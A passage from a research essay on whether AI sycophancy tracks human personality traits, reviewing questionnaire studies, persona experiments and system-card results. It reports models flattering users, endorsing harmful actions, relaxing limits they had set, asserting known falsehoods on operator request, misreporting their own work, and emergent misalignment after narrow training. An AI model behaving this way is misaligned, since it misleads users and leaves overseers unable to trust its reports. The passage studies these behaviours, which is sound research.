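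The directions also reflected how characters talk more than what they are like. When the researchers applied them to quoted dialogue, Little John's blunt lines looked cold and self-interested, although people rate him as a warm companion. Flattery reverses this, since the words are warm but the speaker may be self-interested. A model that relied on manner in the same way might respond to training on flattery as it would to training on kindness.

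A comparison with real people is more encouraging. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave language models 816 Chinese participants' answers to 20 Big Five questions, then had the models fill in nine other questionnaires as each person would, on topics such as stress, coping and self-compassion. For Gemini 2.5, the correlations between scales followed the human pattern closely (R² = .92) but were too strong. The slope was 1.42, so a human correlation of .30 would become about .43. Every language model in the study exaggerated the correlations to some degree.

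A halo effect could produce this exaggeration, but Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that the models' answers contain less of the measurement noise that weakens correlations in human data. Noise would explain the whole slope if the scales had a typical reliability of about 1 / 1.42 ≈ .70, which is believable for short questionnaires. The models that exaggerated most also predicted participants' scores best, which fits this explanation. But participants describe themselves, so their answers may contain a halo too. Also, none of the nine questionnaires measured flattery or giving way.

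The halo objection doesn't defeat the transfer argument. If a model had absorbed popular impressions of which traits go together, changing one trait would still change others, but the changes would follow those impressions rather than the correlations psychologists measure. Side effects could then be larger than the human data suggest, and good traits might rise and fall together.

### A correlation is not a causal slope

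Correlations describe differences between people, whereas a developer changes one model. It's tempting to treat the correlation of .54 that Zhao and colleagues found between Politeness and Compassion as the effect of changing one trait on the other. If it were a causal slope, lowering Politeness by one standard deviation would have this effect:

Change in Compassion: .54 × (−1) = −.54 standard deviations

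In that sample, a standard deviation was 0.60 points for Politeness and 0.75 for Compassion. Someone average on both traits would fall from 3.91 to 3.31 on Politeness and from 3.84 to about 3.44 on Compassion. If scores were normally distributed, this person would then be at about the 29th percentile for Compassion, a noticeable drop but hardly enough to make a kind person callous.

Even if two traits tend to occur together in people, changing one may not change the other, since both may depend on something else, such as upbringing or general goodwill. Taller adults tend to weigh more, for example, but gaining weight doesn't make an adult taller.

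Suppose that each trait has a part of its own and a part that comes from a shared factor. If both traits load equally on the factor, each loading must be about .73, because .73 × .73 ≈ .54. Training could then lower Politeness by one standard deviation in two quite different ways:

Changing only Politeness's own part: Compassion falls by 0

Changing only the shared factor: Compassion falls by .73 × (1 / .73) = 1

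The same correlation of .54 is therefore compatible with no side effect, a complete one, or anything in between. We can't tell from the questionnaire data which part of Politeness a training method will affect.

People sometimes change several traits at once. SMU's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits* describes a study by Nathan Hudson in which participants practised agreeable acts, such as asking a stranger about themselves. After four months they scored lower on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), even if they had said they wanted to increase these traits. This only weakly supports transfer between facets, because the three traits overlap heavily with low Agreeableness.

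The transfer argument may not require politeness to have a causal effect on compassion. If we learn that a stranger is one standard deviation less polite than average, our best guess about their compassion falls by .54 standard deviations, whatever caused the correlation. If training works like evidence about which character the Assistant is, training it to be less polite should shift the model's estimate of the Assistant's compassion in a similar way. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of this idea, in which training updates probabilities over possible characters, but consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

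Even if the idea were correct, .54 would probably be the wrong number, because the relevant correlation is the one the model learned from text. If Liu and colleagues' slope applied to these two traits, that correlation would be about .54 × 1.42 ≈ .77. But an assistant has usually had a lot of other training on how it treats people, so a model might change its picture of a well-established Assistant very little, just as someone who has watched a friend nurse a sick parent for a year won't conclude much from one rude remark.

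A single model also has no obvious standard deviation. Researchers could use the standard deviation across a set of models or across many characters played by one model, but the size of the predicted effect would depend on which they chose.

### Separate signals

Perhaps sycophancy and refusals share no underlying trait because developers trained them separately. A shop assistant may smile to earn a bonus and keep the fire exit clear because a safety rule requires it, but this wouldn't show that a single cheerful and cautious personality explains both. Similarly, a model's praise for the soup shop may come from training on helpfulness ratings, and its refusal over the sedative from training on examples of harmful requests.

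The history of training fits this explanation reasonably well. Bai and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. As RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* notes, they did not focus explicitly on honesty, because they thought other techniques might teach it more efficiently. This kind of training directly discourages helping with a bank robbery, but it has no equally direct signal against a pleasing exaggeration. It could therefore produce a sycophantic yet harmless assistant even if human trait structure played no part.

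Marks and colleagues describe two mechanisms that would deepen the separation. Training a model never to produce a certain kind of content might install something like a filter on all its output, whichever character is speaking. Training for user engagement might teach a model to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. The assistant would then seem eager to please even though none of the characters had that aim.

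Some observations suggest that refusal is at least partly separate from the Assistant's character. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or Assistant in the text, it always changed the subject, as a filter would. Studies have also found internal features that exist only after post-training, some of them related to refusal. These features may have no counterpart in the human characters a model learned about earlier. But Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant's traits might leak into text where the Assistant doesn't appear, and that the new features might extend the Assistant. They don't think the evidence settles how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from its character.

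Behaviours with separate origins can also still affect each other, because both kinds of training adjust the same network and, on the character view, both are evidence about the same Assistant. A single reply can also both yield to the user and fail at harmlessness. Even before it was trained on any harmful stories, the Kimi-K2.6 model in *Story Imprinting* sometimes withdrew its own safe advice after an insult, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of the advice.

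If separate signals are the whole explanation, side effects should depend on how similar the training examples are, not on human personality. For example, teaching a model to stand by its chemistry answers would not affect its refusals, but teaching it to stand by safety advice when the user gets angry might strengthen them.

### When training breaks the usual pattern

Another objection is that training can join traits that rarely go together in people. The insulted helpers in *Story Imprinting* were both friendly and subtly harmful, and the assistant learned that combination from 100 stories without becoming harmful to polite users. In other stories, helpful characters began talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and the assistant learned this too, although helpfulness and talking about bees are not correlated in people. *Story Imprinting* treats its results as a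 complication for the persona selection model, because a language model may match patterns between similar situations as well as infer a familiar type of character.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*. They strengthened and weakened Big Five traits by altering models' internal activity. Changing one trait also changed others, but the pattern differed from a well-known model of how the Big Five correlate in people. Changing a trait can therefore have side effects that psychologists would not predict. Because this kind of steering differs from training, a model trained to change a trait might still follow the human pattern more closely.

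The form of the training text also seems to matter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) induced or reversed broad misbehaviour by steering features linked to misaligned characters. Training on artificial question-and-answer pairs also produced the misbehaviour, but training on related human-written documents with the same content did not reliably do so. Evidently, including a relevant character in the training text is not enough to change the Assistant.

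Narrow harmful training may also weaken a model's ability to keep different characters distinct and coherent, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes. An assistant that became both ruder and less careful after such training might look like a less agreeable person when it had only become less consistent. Researchers could help distinguish the two by testing whether it still plays other characters well.

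The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that the persona selection model is roughly true for now but predicts that it will become less reliable. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning led to a successful answer, and much of that reasoning has little to do with character. The essay is mainly about superintelligent AI, but the point also applies to sycophancy. If training rewards approval, a model could learn habits that earn approval without becoming more like any particular person. Marks and colleagues agree that more post-training could make assistants less like human characters, although they had not noticed this happening in 2025.

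These objections limit the transfer argument more than they refute it. Human trait structure is a reasonable source of predictions when training is mild, resembles ordinary conversation, and doesn't directly teach an unusual combination of traits. It's a much weaker guide when developers train heavily for one measurable result.

### What each account predicts

The four accounts of sycophancy predict different changes in other behaviours when developers train one behaviour. In the table, "honesty" means not deceiving or manipulating people, and "care" means concern for everyone affected. Each prediction concerns behaviour outside the training examples, since an assistant trained to keep its correct answers will obviously keep more of them.

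| Account | Yielding trained down | Flattery trained up | Warmth trained up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Honesty and care unchanged; refusals firmer under pressure | Honesty and care unchanged; refusals weaker under pressure | Care up; honesty and refusals unchanged |
| Politeness | Honesty, care and refusals all down | Unclear: all up if flattery counts as courtesy, all down if it counts as manipulation | Care up; honesty and refusals slightly up |
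| Compassion | Honesty up; care and refusals down | Honesty down; care and refusals up | Honesty down; care and refusals up |
| Insincerity | Little change in any | Honesty down; care and refusals perhaps slightly down | Care up; little change in honesty or refusals |
| Separate signals | Changes only where examples overlap | Changes only where examples overlap | Changes only where examples overlap |

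The Compliance predictions assume that a separate trait produces refusals. If so, making the assistant less deferential would not change that trait and would help the assistant keep refusing when a user complains.

The Politeness account is the worrying one for developers. If giving way and not exploiting people are parts of one trait, training a model to give way less could also make it more willing to exploit people and less likely to refuse harmful requests. Its care for people would fall less, because Compassion is only moderately correlated with Politeness.

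On the Compassion account, compassion leads the assistant both to lie to spare people's feelings and to refuse requests that could harm people. Making it less compassionate should therefore make it more honest but less likely to refuse.

On the Insincerity account, yielding and flattery come from different HEXACO factors that are only weakly correlated, so training against yielding should have few side effects. Training for flattery is riskier because it lowers Honesty-Humility, but that factor correlates with Compassion at just .26, so any loss of care should be small.

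Training a model to yield less is the best way to distinguish the Politeness account from the Compassion account. Both predict weaker refusals, but honesty should fall under the Politeness account and rise under the Compassion account. Finding no side effects would be less informative, because that result would fit the Insincerity account, the separate-signals account and perhaps the Compliance account. Training a model to flatter would help distinguish among these three, because only the Insincerity account clearly predicts that honesty will fall while care and refusals stay much the same.

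Training a model to be warmer is a good test of the Compassion account, because only that account predicts that the model will become less honest. A strong halo effect would instead raise warmth, honesty and refusals together, and researchers could easily mistake that result for support for the Politeness account.

Refusals are the hardest outcome to measure. If an assistant already refuses nearly every obviously harmful request, its refusal rate can hardly rise, and a slight weakening may not show either. Researchers would need to test it with less clear-cut requests, or with a user who keeps pushing after the first refusal.

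## Ratings, questionnaires and assigned characters: measuring models from outside

A model's answers to personality questionnaires are a poor guide to how sycophantic it is. Ratings by people who read its conversations are more informative, and they suggest that yielding and flattery are partly separate. Telling a model to play an agreeable character changes its behaviour in most cases, but the two experiments described below varied Agreeableness as a whole, not its separate facets.

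### What readers see in sycophantic chatbots

Rehani and colleagues designed the Social Sycophancy Scale for conversations without a right answer, such as those about a quarrel or a moral dilemma. They began with 30 statements on nine themes, including agreement, deference, hedging and inauthenticity, which they took from dictionaries and earlier research. In the first study, 291 people read conversations about stress and rated the chatbot on these statements. The researchers kept the eight that worked best and restored eight others they considered theoretically important. The second study cut these 16 to eight, and the third tested those eight on new readers and new conversations.

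Three of the final statements measure Uncritical Agreement, three measure Obsequiousness, and two measure Excitement, meaning enthusiasm about the conversation. The table shows how each correlated with readers' other impressions of the chatbot. Each cell gives the correlation from the second study, followed by the one from the third.

| Perceived sycophancy | Agreeableness | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
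| Overall score | .47, .26 | .32, .24 | −.08, −.11 |
| Uncritical Agreement | .48, .32 | .34, .34 | −.01, .02 |
| Obsequiousness | .29, .04 | .09, −.06 | −.26, −.34 |
| Excitement | .35, .36 | .45, .45 | .24, .25 |

Readers found sycophantic chatbots more agreeable and empathetic, but no more trustworthy. They were judging a chatbot talking to somebody else, and a person being flattered might notice the flattery less. The overall score also combines qualities that readers liked with ones they disliked. Excitement was associated with more trust and Obsequiousness with less. Experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues rated a generally positive tone as slightly non-sycophantic, so a cheerful assistant may score higher on this scale than those experts would think fair.

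The correlation between Uncritical Agreement and Obsequiousness is more useful for the question of facets. It was .61 in the second study, which looks like evidence that yielding and flattery belong together. But half of the chatbots had instructions to agree *and* flatter, while the others had instructions to challenge the user, so the design itself pushed both ratings up or down together. If the two groups were about equal in size, the published averages and standard deviations show how much of the link remains without this effect. The calculation uses covariance, which is a correlation before rescaling:

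Total covariance: .61 × 1.20 × 1.22 ≈ .89

Due to the instructions: (4.46 − 2.70)/2 × (3.82 − 2.17)/2 ≈ .73

Left among chatbots with the same instructions: .89 − .73 = .16

After rescaling, the remainder is a correlation of about .2, and the same calculation gives about .3 for the third study. When the instructions were the same, readers who thought a chatbot agreed too readily were only slightly more likely to think it flattered. This is a reason to measure yielding and flattery separately, as HEXACO does with Flexibility and Sincerity. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because agreement ratings for the sycophantic chatbots were near the top of the scale and had little room to vary.

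A fourth study used language models as raters. GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rated 838 conversations, and all three easily told the sycophantic chatbots from the others but distinguished less well between the kinds of sycophancy. Human readers rated the sycophantic chatbots about 0.4 points higher on Excitement on a five-point scale, while the models rated them about 2 points higher, nearly as large a gap as for agreement. The models seem to have rated sycophantic conversations higher on everything, a pattern that resembles a halo effect. They could be useful for finding sycophancy in large collections of conversations, but they are risky for testing whether yielding and flattery are separate.

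### Models' answers about themselves

Giving the model a questionnaire would take far less work. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, 20 times each. All three averaged about 4.25 out of 5 for Agreeableness, compared with 3.66 for people, which would put the models at roughly the 80th percentile. The scores varied little between runs, but consistent scores can still be inaccurate.

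One known problem is that models tend to agree with statements whatever they contain. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, compared three models with more than a million people who had answered the same 50 statements. Some of the statements were reversed, so the researchers first converted every answer to a common direction, turning a 5 on a reversed statement into a 1. They then calculated:

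Agreement bias = average on direct statements − average on reversed statements

Someone who answers consistently scores near 0, as people did on average, while someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 5 − 1 = 4. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Agreement bias is a particular problem for research on sycophancy, because a readiness to agree with any statement is rather like yielding, yet it can make a model look less accommodating. For example, a model that strongly agreed with all four Cooperation statements in the 120-item IPIP questionnaire, such as "Love a good fight", would get the lowest possible score for avoiding conflict.

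The other problem is that models' answers may not group into traits the way people's do. When people fill in a good Big Five questionnaire, their answers divide into five fairly clean groups. Sühr and colleagues had each model answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different characters, and none of the models' answers formed those groups. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) also failed to recover the Big Five from the answers of OpenAI models. If a model's answers about kindness and cooperation don't vary together, averaging them into an Agreeableness score doesn't measure a single trait.

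All of those models are old, and newer work offers three defences of questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) summarises the best-known, a 2025 study of 18 models by Serapio-García and colleagues. In the largest of those models, scores from a Big Five questionnaire correlated at about .80 to .90 with established benchmarks. When a prompt assigned a personality, the model's text also changed in the expected direction.

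This is good evidence that large models understand the questionnaire and can follow a description of a personality, but weaker evidence that the scores measure a trait the models have when no prompt assigns one. A prompt that describes someone as extremely kind will influence both the questionnaire answers and the writing, so the two will match even if neither reflects the model's usual behaviour.

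The second defence is that human questionnaires cover the wrong things. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours that vary between language models, such as agreeing sycophantically, refusing too much and adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors: Responsiveness, Deference, Boldness, Guardedness and Verbosity. Nearly the same factors appeared in both halves of the data, and most of them still appeared when Contreras left out each developer's models in turn. The gap between direct and reversed items was small, at most 0.22 points, though this figure covers only the 100 items kept in the final version. The models' descriptions of themselves therefore have a structure, but it isn't the Big Five.

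The third defence is that Agreeableness is too broad to predict a specific act. Even in people, correlations between a broad trait and a single behaviour rarely exceed about .20. Questions about the act itself predict it better. For example, to predict whether someone will speak up in tomorrow's meeting, it is more useful to ask if they intend to than if they are generally outspoken.

### Whether the answers predict sycophancy

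*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the third defence on 11 models. In its sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, saw somebody else's conflicting opinion, and answered again. The researchers counted how often the model changed its answer. They also asked it either Big Five questions or questions about its attitudes and intentions regarding this kind of choice, and repeated the procedure under 54 slightly different conditions per model.

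Big Five scores did not predict switching, even when the model had just answered the questionnaire in the same conversation. In each of the sycophancy, honesty and risk-taking tasks, the best Big Five predictor correlated with behaviour at no more than .07. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because the human benchmark is also low. The conditions also differed only in random seed, temperature and system prompt, so there may have been little real variation in Agreeableness to detect.

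The specific questions predicted switching much better at first, with stated intentions correlating with it at .47, about as well as intentions predict behaviour in people. But the correlation fell to −.07 when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. The models' stated intentions stayed fairly stable between the two arrangements (.59), but their switching did not (−.02). The questions had apparently influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. One version asked about exercising independent judgement and the other about deferring when uncertain, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just read about.

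Assigning characters made the models' answers about themselves more consistent, but the correlation with switching in a separate conversation rose only to .09. In the honesty task, which tested whether a model's confidence in factual answers was justified, the correlation between attitudes and behaviour fell only from .67 to .53. So self-reports don't always fail to predict behaviour, but the failure is clearest for sycophancy, perhaps because yielding depends so much on what else is in the conversation.

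All of these correlations compare one model with itself under different conditions. A questionnaire might still show which *models* are more sycophantic, and Kocielnik and colleagues think self-reports can be useful for choosing between models. Contreras tested this more directly and found little support for it. Each of the 25 models responded to 20 ordinary requests five times, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies. The table shows how well each model's self-description matched those ratings.

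| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .31 |

The average correlation was .09. Unreliable ratings explain part of this, since even a perfect questionnaire could correlate at only about √.31 ≈ .56 with the ratings of Deference. They don't explain the result for Guardedness, because readers agreed reasonably well about which models were cautious. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, yet readers rated it among the more guarded models. With only 25 models, each correlation is imprecise, so there could still be a modest positive link for Deference.

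Guardedness was almost unrelated to the other four factors in the models' self-descriptions, with no correlation above .09. This doesn't show that deferring to users is separate from being cautious about harm, because a model's self-described caution doesn't match its observed caution. The finding concerns only how models describe themselves. Guardedness also covers refusing ambiguous requests, not plainly harmful ones such as asking which sedative a rival wouldn't notice in his coffee. Ratings of the models' behaviour would be a better basis for comparing deference and caution, although the ratings for Deference are rather noisy.

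Using another language model as a judge doesn't solve the problem. For Responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the ratings of three model judges but only .18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. A developer who checked a questionnaire against model judges might wrongly conclude that it worked.

### Agreeable characters and agreement with users

Shah and colleagues compared characters instead of models. They used 13 open models, all with 20 billion parameters or fewer. Each model first rated how well 40 Agreeableness statements, ten each for Trust, Altruism, Cooperation and Sympathy, fitted each of 275 short character descriptions. The model then played the character and responded to 4,950 opinions on 33 topics, each followed by a question such as "Don't you agree?" A reply scored 1 for agreeing, 0 for disagreeing and 0.5 for anything in between.

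The positive link in nine models varied widely in strength. The table shows six of the 13 models. The last two columns give the average agreement score for the plain assistant and for the 275 characters.

| Model | Correlation with Agreeableness | Plain assistant | Average character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .87 | .36 | .05 |
| OLMo 3 7B | .85 | .12 | .06 |
| Mistral 7B | .57 | .46 | .29 |
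| MiniCPM4 8B | .22 | .48 | .41 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −.20 | .37 | .59 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −.48 | .39 | .40 |

Among the four exceptions, Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, agreed with essentially everything, whichever character it played. In the other three, more agreeable characters agreed *less* often, most clearly in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model. The link between Agreeableness and yielding therefore depends on the model, and these experiments can't show whether it holds in today's much larger assistants.

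In all nine models with a positive correlation, the average character also agreed less than the plain assistant did. The difference was largest in Llama 3.1 8B. Its more agreeable characters averaged .09, its less agreeable ones .01, and the plain assistant .36. The line that best fits the characters is:

Agreement score = −.11 + .35 × Agreeableness

Agreeableness runs from 0 to 1 here, so even a character at the top of the scale would have a predicted score of only .24. High agreeableness alone therefore can't explain the plain assistant's yielding. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit character anchors a model's behaviour. A character with a job and a history may also come with opinions, which would give the model more basis for choosing one answer over another than it has as a plain assistant.

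The paper's abstract reports a largest effect of d = 2.33, where d is the difference between the more and less agreeable halves of the characters, in standard deviations. The introduction attributes this figure to SmolLM3 3B, but the detailed results give that model 0.46, and the largest effect in any model is 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B. The figure of 0.46 fits the rest of the data better, since SmolLM3's two groups differ by .052 and its characters' scores have a standard deviation of .12, which gives about 0.43. The abstract that Shah and colleagues published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics still has 2.33.

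The scores may also reflect the characters' own opinions rather than sycophancy. Agreeing with an opinion is sycophantic only if the character wouldn't otherwise hold it. One prompt suggests that people who discuss their mental health at work just want attention. A ruthless executive might agree because they already think so, while a kind therapist might disagree out of sympathy for those people. A fairer test would also present each character with the opposite opinion and count how often it agreed with both.

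Judging by the published examples, the characters differ in several traits at once. The disagreeable ones include a private equity partner who strips factories of their assets and a drug company executive who defends soaring prices. The agreeable ones include a monk who has taken a vow of poverty and a therapist for victims of domestic abuse. These characters differ at least as much in greed and compassion as in how readily they give way in an argument, and greed falls under Honesty-Humility in HEXACO.

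The study can't distinguish between the four accounts of sycophancy because it uses a single Agreeableness score that leaves out Straightforwardness and Modesty, and it doesn't measure flattery. It does contain some unused evidence on harmlessness, since its 33 topics include illegal activities and users seeking revenge. Shah and colleagues have released their results by topic, so other researchers could check whether agreeable characters endorse revenge as readily as they endorse an opinion about pop music.

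### Agreeableness in a cooperation game

The experiments by Sakai and colleagues come closer to separating two kinds of agreeable behaviour, although they weren't designed to. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the models played 100 games against each of five fixed strategies, including one that always cooperated and one that always defected.

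Cooperating with these two opponents corresponds roughly to the two kinds of cooperation in HEXACO. Declining to exploit an opponent that always cooperates resembles Honesty-Humility, while continuing to cooperate with one that always defects resembles HEXACO Agreeableness. Both lower the model's score. Over ten rounds, a model that cooperates scores 30 points instead of 50 against the first opponent and 0 instead of 10 against the second.

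In one experiment, the prompt included the model's own Big Five scores from the questionnaire, with one score changed to 1 or 5. Changing Agreeableness affected cooperation more strongly and consistently than changing any other trait. With Agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with the partner who always cooperated. Lowering this one score removed both kinds of cooperation, as we might expect if a model treats Agreeableness as one broad disposition.

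GPT-4o and GPT-5 responded differently when the prompt gave them their actual personality scores, which were high for Agreeableness. GPT-4o became more cooperative with partners who defected or chose at random, and earned less as a result. GPT-5 cooperated almost every time with partners who cooperated or returned cooperation, but hardly changed towards the one who always defected, so it exploited others less without becoming much easier to exploit.

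GPT-5's behaviour in the last round makes this more convincing. Without any personality information, it often defected in the tenth round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Defecting in that round alone would limit cooperation to 90%. Since its cooperation with these partners approached 100% once it had its scores, it must have largely stopped defecting in the last round. The risk of retaliation can't explain that change. However, the prompt gave all five personality scores, so Agreeableness may not have been the only cause.

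A more basic worry is that "Agreeableness: 5" is practically an instruction to cooperate. Sakai and colleagues reply that a model merely matching words would cooperate with everybody, whereas these models adjusted to their opponents. That rules out simple word matching, but a person told to be cooperative would also adjust to a partner who kept cheating, so the models may still have been following an instruction sensibly.

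The same worry applies to any assigned character, and researchers could reduce it by describing one facet and measuring another. If a prompt says only that a character hates arguments and usually lets other people have their way, the character would unsurprisingly accept a wrong answer. Researchers would learn more by testing whether it also praised the chilled-soup shop, kept money it wasn't owed, or named the sedative. The Politeness account implies that this character would be less manipulative than average, while the Insincerity account implies little connection between giving way and manipulation. A second character, described only as charming and insincere, would test the link in the other direction.

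## Observations of deployed assistants

"Accommodating but with firm limits" describes real assistants fairly well if the limits concern explicit requests for dangerous help, because recent models refuse nearly all such requests. The same assistants are much less firm when users ask for approval of something unkind or dishonest they have already done. There is little evidence that sycophancy and refusals are correlated across models, and most published tests measure only one of them.

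### Both scores in one system card

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers both sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. In its automated audit, Claude models probed each tested model in about 4,100 sessions and scored every session on several dozen dimensions, including these two. The audit defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and combines all three in a single score.

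Fable 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier Claude models, but it cooperated with misuse slightly more than Claude Opus 5, released in July. It also did worse on a separate test of plainly harmful requests in seven languages. The table shows how often each model gave no help with the harm. The first column is for the model alone, and the second adds the standing instructions it receives on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site.

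| Model | Model alone | With Claude.ai instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not offered there |

Fable 5.1 is the worst of the five models in the first column and nearly level with the best in the second. The instructions cut its failures from 5.33% to 0.47%, while Opus 5's fell only from 3.66% to 1.46%. A few paragraphs of text can therefore reverse the ranking of two models, which makes it harder to treat a refusal rate as a measure of a model's character.

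Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such replies strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use, so some of the replies graded as failures are closer to the safety advice a clinic might give than to complicity in drug use.

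Anthropic's reviewers found clearer weaknesses in long conversations. Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as a violent extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. A respectable purpose had a similar effect on people in the obedience experiments. But Fable 5.1 still usually refused the most dangerous step. In one test, it helped write messages for a social media campaign but declined to produce the posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people.

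In an earlier pair of Claude models, Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and more robust to misuse. Sycophancy therefore fell in both comparisons, but resistance to misuse improved in this one and declined in the other. The Politeness account, which treats giving way and not exploiting people as parts of one trait, predicts the decline but not the improvement. Neither comparison properly tests this account, because successive models differ in many ways and Anthropic tries to improve both behaviours at once.

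Although Fable 5.1 became less sycophantic, it was more likely than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt (the operator's instructions) asking it to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. If a single habit of deference caused both sycophancy and this compliance, we would expect them to rise or fall together. They might still share a cause if training had discouraged deference to users specifically.

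### What the other companies' results allow

OpenAI's recent system cards are less useful for this comparison. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has sections on disallowed content, attempts to defeat safeguards, and factual errors, but none on sycophancy. The same is true of the August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models most people use in ChatGPT.

The July card measures emotional reliance, or how well a model avoids encouraging users to depend on it, which overlaps a little with eagerness to please. Across the card's seven models, from GPT-5.1 to the three versions of GPT-5.6, scores for emotional reliance and for handling requests about violent crime correlate at only about .18. That figure could easily be noise, because there are only seven models, they are closely related, and the prompts are deliberately difficult. OpenAI also treats encouraging dependence as a safety violation,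 so the measure is a poor substitute for a sycophancy score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Astra also misreported its own work a quarter as often as Sol in coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting. But an assistant that accurately reports which tests it ran can still praise a user's bad business plan.

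The SycEval and ELEPHANT tests, which gave Google's Gemini opposite rankings, don't measure refusals. None of these sources reports both sycophancy and refusal scores for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the same test, so they can't show whether the more sycophantic of these companies' assistants are also easier to misuse.

### Approval for things users have already done

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge what users say they have done, whereas most refusal tests measure whether a model will help with a harmful act. They compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the actions involved deception, illegality or other harm.

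Some of the requests were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. This selection guarantees that the human readers look stern in comparison. But the models also endorsed a high share, 47%, of the actions in a separate set of statements describing harmful behaviour.

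A sycophantic assistant can be harmless in the narrow sense of not giving serious help with harm, yet still have harmful effects. Suppose the owner of the soup shop admits to having posted fake reviews of the rival café, and the assistant replies that anyone under such pressure would have done the same. The assistant hasn't supplied a sedative or written a review, but its reply could still hurt the rival, who is now less likely to get an apology. In experiments with about 2,400 people, Cheng and colleagues found that even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it.

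The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists five values that help describe the difference: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The reply about the fake reviews shows too little care for the rival and perhaps too little honesty, even if it breaks no rule against assisting with harm. The list implies that a refusal rate, which mainly reflects harm minimization, can't be used to measure honesty or care, though it doesn't show that the values are separate inside a model. The document also makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, so assistants are designed to accommodate users to some degree.

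### When models correct users and when they go along

Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Company You Keep*, also had users describe bad behaviour, but varied its severity. They wrote 64 scenarios based on a questionnaire for the Dark Triad, the traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Each scenario had mild, medium and serious versions, all ending with the user asking for reassurance. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Next 80B replied to all 192 prompts, and GPT-4o classified the replies. Its labels matched the majority view of three human judges in about 83% of a sample of 55.

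The models challenged or redirected the user in 90.4% of the 768 replies. They reinforced the behaviour in 3.8% (29 replies), gave a mixed response in 5.1%, and refused to engage in 0.8%. Of the 29 reinforcing replies, 28 came from the two open models, one came from GPT-5, and none came from Claude.

Severity made a large difference. Qwen corrected the user in every serious case but reinforced the behaviour in 23.4% of the mild ones. Those 15 replies were about half of all the reinforcing replies in the study. Llama's rate was eight times as high for mild cases as for medium ones. For the open models at least, this fits the suggestion that an assistant may generally give way to users unless the danger is obvious. But an assistant with a stable concern for other people should also become less critical as the behaviour becomes milder, so this pattern alone doesn't show which explanation is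 right.

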